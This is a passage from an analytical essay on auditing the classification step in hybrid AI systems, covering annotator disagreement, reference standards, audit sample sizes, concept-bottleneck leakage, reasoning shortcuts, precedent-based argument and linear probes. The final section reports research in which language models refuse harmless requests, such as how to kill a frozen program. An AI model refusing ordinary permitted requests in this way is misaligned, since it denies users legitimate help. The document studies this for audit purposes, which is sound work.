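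Small error rates add up when a rule layer needs many labels. If a classifier is right 95% of the time on each of the 26 factors in the CATO catalogue, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 26 right for a given case is 0.95²⁶, or about 26%. Some errors won't change the verdict, because the factor doesn't matter in that case or another error cancels it out. But an explanation that lists the factors would contain at least one mistake about three times in four, sometimes even when the predicted winner was correct.

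Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, whose argument for explaining factor ascription dates from 2021, ran their own test in 2023. They used 673 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and trained a language model of the time to identify which factors were present. Before one can say how well such a model does, someone must supply the right answers, and their human annotators often disagreed. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

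κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was about 0.55. If both annotators say "present" half the time, pₑ is 0.5 and a kappa of 0.55 means that they agree on 77.5% of cases. A model that copied one annotator perfectly would then still be "wrong" on 22.5% of cases by the judgement of the other.

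The model's accuracy on a factor also means little unless it beats the score from always giving the more common answer, which can be very high when a factor is rare. Even a perfect score would have left the harder question unanswered, because the model predicted only whether a factor was at issue in a case, not how the court had resolved it. For example, a common complaint under the right to a fair hearing is that a trial took too long. A label marking delay as an issue shows a lawyer what to read about, but the verdict depends on whether four years was too long for this trial, given its complexity and who caused the adjournments. A rule layer needs that answer too, because its rule specifies what follows if the delay was unreasonable.

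Neither experiment measures what current models can do. SMILE's methods date from the 2000s, and a system that reads text as well as today's language models would surely close part of the gap. Zhang and Ashley's near-perfect detection of CATO's factors suggests as much, but their passages were short and expressed one factor at most. A real opinion runs for many pages, mixes several factors, and includes facts that the two sides describe differently. GPT-6 Astra followed stated definitions almost perfectly in Wu and Xiao's questions, which suggests that misreading is becoming a small part of the problem, at least when the model is given the definition.

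I expect that rerunning Ashley and Brüninghaus's 2009 experiment with a model of that strength would recover most of the lost accuracy on plain factors, such as whether the parties signed a confidentiality agreement, but less on factors over which trained annotators disagree, because those have no single right label in the experiment's design. To find out how much, researchers would need several people to label each case without knowing who won, and would then run the same rule layer on each person's labels and on the model's. If the verdicts differed as much between people as between people and the model, the fault would lie less with the learned component than with the assumption that the facts of a case have one correct label.

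## What an audit of classification needs

If trained people disagree about how to label a case, a reviewer checking a learned component has to decide whose answer to check it against. The system also has to keep more than the label, or she will have nothing to check.

A classification is auditable if the system's record of it lets an independent reviewer reconstruct, test and dispute it. Auditability differs from accuracy (the label is right), explainability (someone can state the reasons for the label in terms a person can follow) and contestability (the person affected can get the label reconsidered and changed).

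The Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona was largely auditable. The NTSB used its data to reconstruct, second by second, how the software had classified her. But the labels were wrong, the timeline doesn't show why the software classified her as a vehicle, and she had no chance to object.

A care robot could have any of the other properties alone. If it always read its patients correctly but deleted its data after each wash, it would be accurate, but no inspector could confirm this. If it counted only a five-centimetre pull of the arm as refusal, anyone could understand its labels, though many would be wrong and nobody could show which without stored readings. If a home reversed a label whenever a relative complained, its labels would be contestable, but the home would not know whether the relative was right.

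### One wash, seven entries

Suppose the robot kept washing the woman after her arm stiffened, and an inspector opens the record a month later. The record might look like this, with invented values.

| Entry | At the basin | What the inspector could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Pressure readings, sound, yesterday's agreement to a wash | See what the system had to go on, then change one reading and see whether the label changes |
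| Version of the definition | Version 3: consent needs a sign of willingness and expires overnight | Judge the label by the definition in force that day, and notice that yesterday's agreement had expired |
| Label | "consent: yes" | Confirm that the rule layer derived the right verdict from it |
| Score | 0.25 that she is unwilling | See how close the case was, and check whether a quarter of the patients with this score really were unwilling |
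| Threshold | 0.29 | Recompute the label, ask who chose the costs behind the number, and count the washes that a threshold of 0.2 would have stopped |
| Evidence relied on | No spoken refusal | Compare it with her file, where a nurse has noted that she rarely speaks |
| Model version | 2.4 | Run the same model again, and find the other washes it labelled |

The evidence is the hardest entry to fill in, because storing every sensor reading doesn't show which readings affected the score. Techniques for identifying those readings vary in reliability, so the entry should name the one used.

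The fullest record of the input is a video of a woman being washed, which she may not want the home to keep. If the home keeps only the pressure readings, the inspector can rerun a model that uses pressure alone but can't see whether the woman grimaced.

Every entry also needs a date, and someone has to act on it, because a label can go stale as it did in Minab.

### The missing answer key

With all seven entries, the inspector can establish that the robot reached "consent: yes" in the way its designers intended. To find out whether the woman consented, the inspector has to compare the label with a reference standard, the judgements used to check a classifier's labels. The reference standard for a quick blood test can be a slower and better test, but for consent it is usually what other people say about the same recording.

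*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) treats such labels as measurements of a construct, social scientists' term for something that nobody can observe directly. Socioeconomic status is a construct, and income is one way to measure it, although income understates the status of a wealthy artist who earns little.

An audit needs to check whether a measure is reliable and whether it is valid. A reliable measure gives similar results for similar inputs at different times. One respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness and 96 the next year, which suggests that the model was not reliable. Validity is the degree to which the results capture the construct being measured.

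A measure can be perfectly reliable and still have poor validity. American health systems choose patients for extra-care programmes with models that predict the cost of each patient's care, assuming that the patients who cost most need most. But costs depend on access to care as well as on illness, and Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs could have passed the model, because actual costs were as flawed a measure of need as the predictions.

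Some constructs are also contested, meaning that people understand them in conflicting ways. Jacobs and Wallach think these constructs can still be worth measuring, but they want developers to state which understanding they are measuring. Suppose the care home's reference labels come from nurses who count "go on, then" as consent. Those labels measure consent as communication, so a component that tracked what patients actually wanted would appear wrong whenever a patient agreed only out of politeness. Choosing between the two understandings is a dispute about values, and Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should have it openly, because patients are unlikely to be able to follow it once the choice is built into a formula.

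### Disagreement as error and as information

Developers typically ask several people to label each training example and keep the majority's answer, which treats those who disagreed as mistaken. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) object that whose judgement counts then depends on who happened to do the labelling, and not on a deliberate choice.

Some raters in the minority are mistaken. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans judged the safety of the same 350 conversations with a chatbot that other people had tried to provoke. The researchers discarded 19 of these raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 still disagreed a great deal, and the researchers say they cannot yet fully separate sincere differences from carelessness.

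Having the same person label a case twice would help an audit detect random error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines the use of language models as judges, relies on a standard distinction between random error, which makes repeated measurements inconsistent, and systematic error, which doesn't. If a nurse labels a recording "consent: yes" on Monday and "consent: no" a week later, at least one label is a mistake. If she always counts stiffening as refusal and her colleague never does, labeling the recordings again won't resolve their disagreement, because they are applying different standards.

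Experts can differ in this systematic way too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health on eight five-point scales. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 depending on the scale, on a measure where anything under 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed somewhat more over replies about suicide than over replies about ADHD.

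Agreement was worst on the scale for whether the chatbot made its limits clear. One psychiatrist gave a high mark only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the second gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases. Averaging those marks gives a 3, which fits neither standard.

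Jafari and colleagues rightly conclude that averaging cannot resolve such differences. But this disagreement is about interpretation. If the psychiatrists had agreed in advance that a chatbot must say it is not a professional, they could have marked that scale almost by searching the text. Their different tolerance for risk in a reply to a suicidal person would be much harder to write down as a rule.

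Written guidance increases agreement. Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Legal Reasoning*, had four senior law students sort paragraphs from Supreme Court opinions by whether the judge applied the law mechanically or considered its consequences. The students agreed more after they adopted a chart that broke the choice into a series of questions, but after weeks of practice their agreement reached only 0.63 on a measure that works much like kappa. People who use the same chart also tend to agree whether or not its questions draw the line in the right place, so the rise can't show that they do.

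Breaking a verdict into narrower questions may help for the same reason. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, had 27 law students label the legal factors in cases about fair trials. The students agreed on 90% of the labels, but their kappa of 0.57 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 76%. In a separate study, students who predicted the outcomes of cases from the facts reached a kappa of only about 0.25. The comparison is imperfect because the students who labelled factors had more training and were reading the court's own legal analysis. Mumford and colleagues also had no labels from experienced lawyers to check either group against.

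### Cases that could have ended otherwise

Sometimes the right label depends on what would have happened if people had acted differently. About 70% of Americans admitted to hospital after cardiac arrest die there, many of them after doctors and relatives decide to withdraw life support because recovery seems hopeless. After such a death, nobody can find out whether the patient would have woken up.

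*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) uses the term label indeterminacy for situations in which some labels are unknowable and every way of estimating them involves an arbitrary choice or an unverifiable assumption. The study used records of 2,676 comatose patients. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 1,650 of them, and a panel of 38 specialists had estimated many of these patients' chances of waking if treatment had continued.

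The researchers then trained ten models to predict recovery, varying only how each handled the 1,650 patients. One was trained without these patients. Another labelled them all "no recovery", on the assumption that the doctors had always been right. A third used the most optimistic of three specialists' estimates for each patient. On patients whose outcome was known, all ten models did equally well, ranking a patient who recovered above one who didn't about 92% of the time.

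The models diverged sharply on the other 1,650 patients. Doctors often treat a 1% chance of recovery as the point below which withdrawal is reasonable. At that threshold, the model that excluded these patients would have recommended withdrawal for 30% of them, the model that relied on the doctors' judgment for 52%, and the model that relied on the most optimistic specialist for 0.6%. For 323 patients, almost a fifth, one model gave a chance of recovery of 1% or less while another gave more than 10%. An inspector with complete records from all ten models and every observed outcome could still have no grounds for preferring one model.

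In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose evaluating a model separately on patients with known outcomes and patients without them. They compare predictions for the first group with the actual outcomes and predictions for the second with specialists' estimates, which they treat as evidence of what experts believe and not as the truth. When they adjusted their own model to agree more closely with the specialists, it generally became less accurate on the known cases, a trade-off that a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

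On the counterfactual account, harm always has this problem. Consent has it in part, because whenever the robot lets go, the home can't learn whether the patient would have been content for it to continue.

### Who disagrees about harm, and by how much

Disagreement may arise because people from different groups see harm differently. There is evidence for this, but it is weaker than summaries usually suggest. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups, defined by age, gender and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. Agreement was low, at 0.24, partly because the researchers had chosen images on which earlier raters were split.

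The average gaps between groups were small. A woman gave a higher harm score than a man with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a white one, and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest groups. Differences were larger for certain images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and found that Black, South Asian and Latino panels would each probably have flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) of the 450 images chosen for bias that panels of everyone else would have passed.

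Two studies from 2026 suggest that differences in judgment come more from individuals than from groups. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to a chatbot, most of them borderline. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved children or crime, explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' backgrounds and values explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Most of the variation was left unexplained, and presumably reflects how each person read each request.

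Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, re-analysed existing collections of hateful and offensive comments. In the two they compared in full, no characteristic of the raters had a reliable effect by itself, but some mattered in combination with the text. In one collection, for example, hateful words raised the ratings given by older people more than those given by younger people. An earlier analysis of that collection had found effects of demographics alone. Maurer and colleagues suspect that these vanished because their own method accounts for some people rating more harshly than others.

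An auditor therefore needs to recruit several people from each group, since one from each wouldn't capture the range of opinion. She also needs enough examples of the content they disagree about.

### Choosing a reference standard

Four answers are on offer to the question of whose labels should count, and the studies of disagreement bear on all of them.

A majority vote is easy to take and to defend when nearly all labellers agree. When they disagree, the result depends on who was recruited. Gordon and colleagues built a classifier for toxic comments that predicts how each labeller would vote, so that its user can choose a jury, such as six women and six men. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-white members as juries mirroring the original pool of labellers would have, and 14% of the classifications changed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks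 Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that a majority vote can erase the judgement of the people most exposed to a harm.

Experts know the policy, but they can be stricter or more lenient than the public. In Aroyo and colleagues' data, the company's safety experts and the majority of the raters labeled 34% of the conversations differently. In 30% of the conversations, the experts found a problem that the majority passed, and the reverse happened in only 4%. A classifier that copied the experts perfectly would thus be wrong about a third of the conversations by the public's standard. The pattern reversed for bias in Rastogi and colleagues' images, where raters trained in safety policy missed much of what the diverse raters considered harmful.

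The people whom a decision affects have a stronger claim than either, since a wrong label harms them and they may notice what others miss. But they also disagree with each other. Four annotators judged harms to disabled people for *DisaBench* (2026), and each tended to give the highest ratings to the kinds of harm closest to their own disability. Their agreement on whether a chatbot's reply was harmful or safe averaged only 0.31. Of the replies they agreed on, 17.5% were harmful. After a fifth person ruled on the disputed ones, the figure across all replies was 23.6%, so dropping the disputes would have made the chatbots look safer. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) also stresses how much attitudes to reclaimed slurs vary within the communities that use them.

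In a question of consent, only one person is affected. The inspector's best way to find out what a rigid arm meant may be to ask the woman, soon afterwards, whether she wanted the robot to stop. If she has dementia, her answer may be unreliable, and the inspector would then have to ask somebody who knows her.

The remaining option is to report how the reviewers split, for example that seven of ten saw a refusal. This preserves the most information, but the robot still has to hold on or let go, so someone must decide how many votes are enough to count as a refusal. Gordon and colleagues also point out that a percentage alone omits who disagreed and why.

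These options work better together than as alternatives. Before the audit begins, the home can name one standard for judging whether a label was right, such as the patient's own answer or a panel of nurses and residents. It can also store each reviewer's label separately, so that anyone who prefers another standard can recalculate the results. The audit should then give the error rate on cases where reviewers agree and handle the disputed cases separately. For those, it should check whether the component disagrees with the reviewers more often than they disagree with one another.

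### How many cases to check

Even with an agreed standard, a reviewer can check only a sample. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, this is about 5%, which is why the *ThinkJev* experiment required 300 faultless groups of answers. A reviewer who finds no errors in 300 cases can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. For other sample sizes with no errors, this upper limit is about 3/n.

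The cases must be independent and drawn at random from those the claim covers. Three hundred washes of the same five patients show little about a sixth patient. An overall error rate can also hide the errors that matter. If only 5% of patients are unwilling, a sample of 300 contains about 15 of them. If the robot makes no mistakes on those 15, it could still misread up to 18% of unwilling patients, since a robot with that error rate would get all 15 right about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵).

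Checking only the cases a system flags makes this much worse. Suppose a classifier screens 100,000 chatbot replies, 1,000 of them harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

A reviewer who reads all 1,890 flagged replies will find that more than half are false alarms, but she won't find any of the 100 harmful replies the classifier missed. Those are among the unflagged replies, where about 1 in 1,000 is harmful. If she reads 300 random unflagged replies, she has a 74% chance of finding nothing harmful. Even then, up to 1% of the unflagged replies, or about 980, could be harmful, and the classifier might be catching fewer than half of all harmful replies.

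She would have to read about 2,900 unflagged replies to have a 95% chance of seeing even one miss, and nearly 30,000 to see 30. Recorded scores reduce the reading. Suppose that 80 of the 100 misses are among the 8,000 unflagged replies that scored just below the threshold. A random 3,000 of those should contain about 30 misses, against about 3 in a random 3,000 from all the unflagged replies. She must still sample some low-scoring replies, because the classifier's most confident mistakes are there, and weight the two samples by the size of the groups they came from.

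When real misses are rare, reviewers' errors can outnumber them. Suppose 10,000 random unflagged replies include about 10 real misses, and a reviewer wrongly judges 1% of the harmless replies to be harmful. That would add about 100 false misses, so the audit would report about eleven times the true rate. If a second reviewer had to agree, and made errors at the same rate but independently, only about 1 of the 100 would remain. But if the errors came from a standard both reviewers share, the second would confirm nearly all of them.

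## Methods for opening the classification step

The evidence for the label is the hardest part of the care robot's record to fill in. A model that reads a written policy can also write out its reasoning, but that reasoning may not match the process that produced the label. Four other methods reveal more. Designers can make the system record smaller findings that together determine the label, or have it compare the case with settled cases. Reviewers can change one feature of a case to see whether the label changes, or look inside the trained model for a representation of the concept.

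### Awake, informed, not withdrawn

A care home could split consent into three findings: the patient is awake, someone has told her what the robot is about to do, and she has not withdrawn her agreement. The learned component produces each finding, and a fixed rule gives "consent: yes" only if all three hold. The record for the woman at the basin might read "awake: yes, informed: yes, withdrawn: no". Her son knows that she wasn't wearing her hearing aid when the robot announced the wash, so he disputes only the "informed" finding.

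Researchers call a network built this way a concept bottleneck model. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it as an encoder g, which turns the input into scores for named concepts, ĉ = g(x), followed by a classifier head f, which turns those scores into the label, ŷ = f(ĉ). For the robot this means C(x) = f(g(x)). Since f receives only ĉ, two patients can get different labels only if their concept scores differ. A reviewer can also change "informed: yes" to "informed: no" by hand and see whether the label changes.

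That guarantee is weaker than it looks, because a concept's score can also encode other information. Suppose the network scores awake patients at 0.91 for "awake" if they seem content and at 0.81 if they seem distressed. Both scores count as "awake", so checking the findings reveals no mistakes. But f can learn to output "consent: no" when the score is 0.81. The label then depends on the patient's apparent mood, while the record shows only that she was awake.

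Leakage occurs when a model uses a concept to encode information other than what the concept is meant to represent. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model improves its score for the correct label "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Leakage does not lower accuracy, so the usual tests don't reveal it.

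Researchers measure it with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits that knowing A provides about B. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage in concept i as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where Cᵢ is the true value of the concept, Ĉᵢ is the network's version of it and Y is the label. Suppose half the patients in a collection of recordings are willing, and 90% of the willing and 90% of the unwilling are awake. Knowing whether a patient is awake then provides 0 bits about her willingness. If the network's score for "awake" nevertheless separates the two groups perfectly, it provides 1 bit, which is all there is to know about the label.

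*Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated task leakage for four designs. It also calculated leakage between concepts, which occurs when two predicted concepts carry more information about each other than their true values do.

| Design | Task leakage | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
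| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based design scores near zero on leakage because it predicts the label from the image, not the concepts, so its concepts don't need to encode extra information. In a care home, this would be worse than leakage. The son could prove that his mother was not informed and get the finding corrected, but the label would stay the same.

The figures come from a single training run, so the smaller gaps between designs may not mean much. How to measure leakage is also unsettled. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that their measure depends on the classifier used to estimate the information, and they tested it mainly on synthetic data.

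One remedy is to give f only yes-or-no answers, so that it cannot distinguish 0.91 from 0.81. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc fix. But the network can then pass extra information only by giving some wrong answers, and a reviewer who checks the findings can catch those.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* defends leakage because holding a network strictly to its list of concepts can make its labels much less accurate. The care home's list could cause such an error because it leaves out voluntariness. If the woman agreed only because her daughter threatened to stop visiting, all three findings would be correct, but the label "consent: yes" would be wrong. If the microphone had picked up the threat, a leaky network might get the label right by lowering the score for "informed", but the record would then contain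 a false reason for a correct label.

Several designs have an open bypass instead. The head computes f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is an extra summary of the input that is not tied to any named concept. A home could compute each label with and without ψ(x) and record both. Where the labels differ, the named findings do not account for the decision. If they differ often, the list of findings is probably missing something, and the inspector can look through those cases to find out what.

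### Right labels from wrong concepts

A hybrid system can also reach the right label from wrong findings. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut and illustrates it with a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Engineers train the car's network only on whether it should have stopped. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights, and red lights for pedestrians, still stops exactly when it should. More data does not help, because the correct network and the one that swaps them make the same predictions for every possible combination of lights and pedestrians.

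The confusion does no harm until a rule treats the two concepts differently. If engineers put the same network in an ambulance that may pass red lights but must stop for people, the ambulance would stop for red lights but not for people.

The rule for consent has the same weakness, because it requires all three findings and their order makes no difference. If the home trains the network only on the final label, the network can match the three names to the three findings in six ways without changing any label, and only one of the six is right. If the network swapped "awake" and "informed", for example, the record would read "awake: yes, informed: no" for a patient who knew all about the wash but had fallen asleep.

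*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind in the rules and gives an algorithm for detecting them. Designers can therefore check the rules for possible shortcuts before a wrong record appears. The remedy is to give the network some direct evidence about the concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) does this with prototypes, which are typical examples that the network compares with new inputs. In principle, a few recordings that nurses have marked separately as "asleep" or "not informed" would rule out the five wrong arrangements.

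Labelling every finding in every recording would also prevent shortcuts, and the original concept bottleneck models rely on such labels. But it would triple the nurses' work and would not prevent leakage, which can occur even when the network gets every finding right.

### Arguing from settled cases

Courts often justify a classification by citing an earlier case that was at least as doubtful but was classified the same way, without defining the term further. HYPO and CATO, programs that modelled American trade-secret law, generated arguments of this kind in three steps. One side cites a decided case that shares factors with the new one. The other side points to a difference or cites a case that went the opposite way. The first side then tries to show that the difference doesn't matter. For example, if the precedent involved deception and the new case involves bribery, the first side can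 answer that both are improper means of getting a secret.

These moves take the factors as given. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2022) also provides arguments for the earlier step of deciding which factors are present, each with a list of standard objections. One argument uses a past case to set a cut-off on a scale, just as a past case of 15 months abroad made 17 months a long stay. In *National Rejectors*, a company had sent its engineering drawings to about 100 customers and bidders without limiting how they could use them, and the court counted this as disclosure to outsiders. By this argument, a company that sends its drawings to 150 people in the same way has also disclosed them.

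The objections show how far the precedent reaches:

- With 90 recipients it settles nothing, because the true cut-off may lie below 100.
- With far more than 100, a stronger factor, disclosure to the public, may apply instead.
- If some other court held that 200 recipients did not count, someone must find out what distinguished the two cases.

A care home's review panel could set the robot's cut-offs by ruling on individual cases. If the panel rules that a patient's push of 15 newtons was a refusal, a similar patient's push of 18 newtons also counts as one, while a push of 12 remains undecided. A threshold that a designer picks in advance would classify the 12-newton push whether or not anybody had thought about such a patient.

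Most cases differ in more than one respect, and Prakken and van Woerkom (2025), in *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, set out the rule that AI and law researchers use for them. Let Pro be the factors that favour the outcome of the precedent and Con the factors against it. A precedent G forces the same outcome in a new case F if

Pro(G) ⊆ Pro(F) and Con(F) ⊆ Con(G)

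The new case has every factor that supported the outcome in the old case and no additional factors against that outcome. Suppose the panel has ruled that a patient refused when she went rigid and turned her face away, even though she had held out her arm.

| New patient | Signs of refusal | Signs of consent | Does the ruling force "refused"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rigid, face turned away, grimace | Held out her arm | Yes |
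| B | Rigid, face turned away | Held out her arm, said "go on, then" | No, there is a new sign of consent |
| C | Rigid | None | No, she did not turn her face away |

A rule layer could run this test on every label the learned component produces. If the component gives patient A "consent: yes", the label contradicts a settled case, and the robot should let go. This way, the precedent constrains the decision. If the home looked up a precedent only after the son complained, the precedent might justify the label, but it would have had no part in producing it.

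Two panels may also have ruled inconsistently. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) covers cases where one precedent forces one outcome and another forces the opposite, so the facts alone leave the answer uncertain. A score of 0.5 might mean that the home's panels disagree, or only that the sensor readings were poor.

The test needs enough settled cases, which is a serious limit if one compares whole cases. CATO's 26 factors allow 2²⁶ combinations, about 67 million, so a lawyer can nearly always find a difference between two cases. Bench-Capon proposes comparing cases one issue at a time, for example only on whether the company kept its information secret. In his scheme no issue depends on more than five things, so each has at most 32 combinations, and he estimates that fewer than 150 precedents would settle all of trade-secret law as CATO represents it.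 Splitting consent into separate findings would help in the same way, because a ruling on whether one patient withdrew her agreement could apply to another patient even if the two had been told different things about the wash.

### What a panel writes down

Recording a finding also affects how widely a ruling applies. Prakken and van Woerkom illustrate this with a family in which two parents, Jo and Jack, want to be consistent about ice cream. Jo let Max have some because he folded his clothes, although he was inattentive in class. Emma made her bed but interrupted her teacher, and Jack must decide whether Jo's decision commits him to giving her ice cream.

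If Emma's record contains only what she did, the answer is no, because she did not fold her clothes. If both children's records include the finding "tidied the room", the answer is yes, because that finding earned Max his ice cream.

Bench-Capon objects that this binds Jack too tightly, because he may reasonably think that interrupting a teacher is worse than daydreaming. Prakken and van Woerkom reply that findings can have strengths, and they give Max's behaviour at school a value of 3. Emma interrupted and Max did not, so nothing in Jo's decision implies that her behaviour was at least as good as his, and Jack may refuse. In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon argues that intermediate findings should not bind later decisions at all but are invaluable in explaining them.

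Each time a review panel writes up a case, it must choose how broadly to describe the facts. Broader wording protects more people but leaves more to the next classification. If the panel records that a woman "went rigid", its ruling protects other patients who go rigid. If it records that she "resisted with her body", the ruling also protects patients who twist away or clench their fists, but only if someone classifies those movements as resistance.

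### Letting a model handle the precedents

Language models compared cases poorly in 2025. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on pairs of cases with four CATO factors each. The models were right 65% to 92% of the time when asked whether a given difference between two cases could be played up or explained away. When asked to list all the differences that mattered, they gave exactly the right list 11% to 34% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but the researchers got the correct answers from a program that applies the formal rules, so a learned component is needed only to identify the factors, not to compare the cases.

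Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, use a language model to identify which past credit-card applications are relevant to a new one and which factors they contain, and a formal procedure to do the rest. This worked better than putting all the cases into a single prompt, but only when the new application had many factors. They acknowledge that the two steps the model performs remain a black box.

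Their test was also easier for the model than real files would be. They had a language model write each application from a list of factors and kept the application only if a model could recover the same list from the text. This excluded applications whose factors were hard to identify, which are the ones applicants would dispute.

A classifier can justify its labels by past cases with little loss of accuracy. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2023) describes a classifier that uses stored cases as arguments for its labels. When predicting whether American defendants would reoffend, it was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 67.5% for an ordinary decision tree. But the system learns from data which features make two cases comparable, so anyone who disputes a comparison is still disputing something learned.

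### Changing one thing at a time

A home can also examine a component without any access to its workings, by giving it cases that differ in a single respect. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, used this method on networks that had learned a legal rule from examples. The rule was an invented one, from a 1993 study by Bench-Capon, about a benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant had to meet six conditions:

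- be at least 60 if a woman or 65 if a man
- have paid at least four of the last five contributions
- be the patient's spouse
- not be absent from the UK
- have less than £3,000 in capital
- live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient was staying there, or at least 50 miles away if not

After training on 2,400 examples, the networks decided about 99% of ordinary test cases correctly. Steging and colleagues then made test cases in which five conditions always held, so the answer depended on the sixth. The networks scored between 50% and 53% when the sixth condition was age and 50% when it was distance. A network that ignored distance would also score 50%.

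The high score came from how the examples were made. Applicants who did not qualify failed about four conditions on average, and checking only four of the six conditions was enough to decide almost 99% of cases, so the networks could score well without learning the other two. Training on 50,000 examples of the same kind raised the scores on age and distance only to between 60% and 67%. When Steging and colleagues instead used 50,000 examples in which each rejected applicant failed exactly one condition, the simplest network scored 98.5% on age and 97% on distance.

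A repeat of the experiment used a real law, the Dutch rule on when someone must pay for damage. The rule depends on ten yes-or-no features, which makes 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 examples scored 98% to 99% on ordinary tests. They scored 91% to 94% on tests of one condition in the rule, that the act can be imputed to the person, meaning that the law holds the person responsible for it.

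The condition was met in seven out of eight of these test cases, so a network that always answered "must pay" would score 87.5%. Steging and colleagues report that the networks still ordered payment in 87.5% of the cases where it was not met, though their accuracy figures imply a lower rate, between about half and three-quarters, which is still far too high. Such a system would decide almost all cases correctly overall while wrongly ordering most people with this particular defence to pay.

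The care robot's inspector could make similar tests from recordings. Some would change a feature that should affect the classification, such as replacing the pressure readings from a rigid arm with those from a relaxed one. Others would change an irrelevant feature, such as the time of day, to check whether the component had learned the habits of hurried nurses. The inspector could test the son's complaint the same way. If his mother's recording scores 0.25 with either a rigid or a relaxed arm, the rigidity of her arm made no difference to the decision, and the son would be right to object that the robot ignored it.

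Such tests find only the gaps that someone thought to look for. Steging and colleagues could make their tests because they had the complete rule and knew the right answer to every case. Nobody has a complete list of what counts towards consent, and for many altered recordings the home would need a reference standard to determine the correct label. Edited recordings may also be unrealistic. A relaxed arm together with a sharp intake of breath might never occur in a real patient, in which case the component's reaction to it would show little about how it classifies recordings of real patients.

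### Looking inside the model

The remaining method examines a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on these numbers. The probe computes a score, w · h + b, where h is the list of activations and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If the score reliably separates harmful requests from harmless ones, the activations contain information about harm, and w is the direction in which the activations for the two kinds of request differ.

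In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a direction in language models that represents harmfulness and is separate from the known direction that controls refusal, which many researchers had taken to represent both. They tested each direction by steering, which means adding it to a model's activations while the model runs. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the models' judgement of whether the request was harmful. *HARC* (2026) found the same separation in five families of models.

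In terms of D = R(C(x)), harmfulness belongs to the classification C and refusal to the decision D. Zhao and colleagues find that a model may refuse a request even when it internally treats the request as harmless. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, although it internally treats the request as harmless. An auditor who uses refusals as labels would record a misclassification and might add examples to teach the model a classification it already makes.

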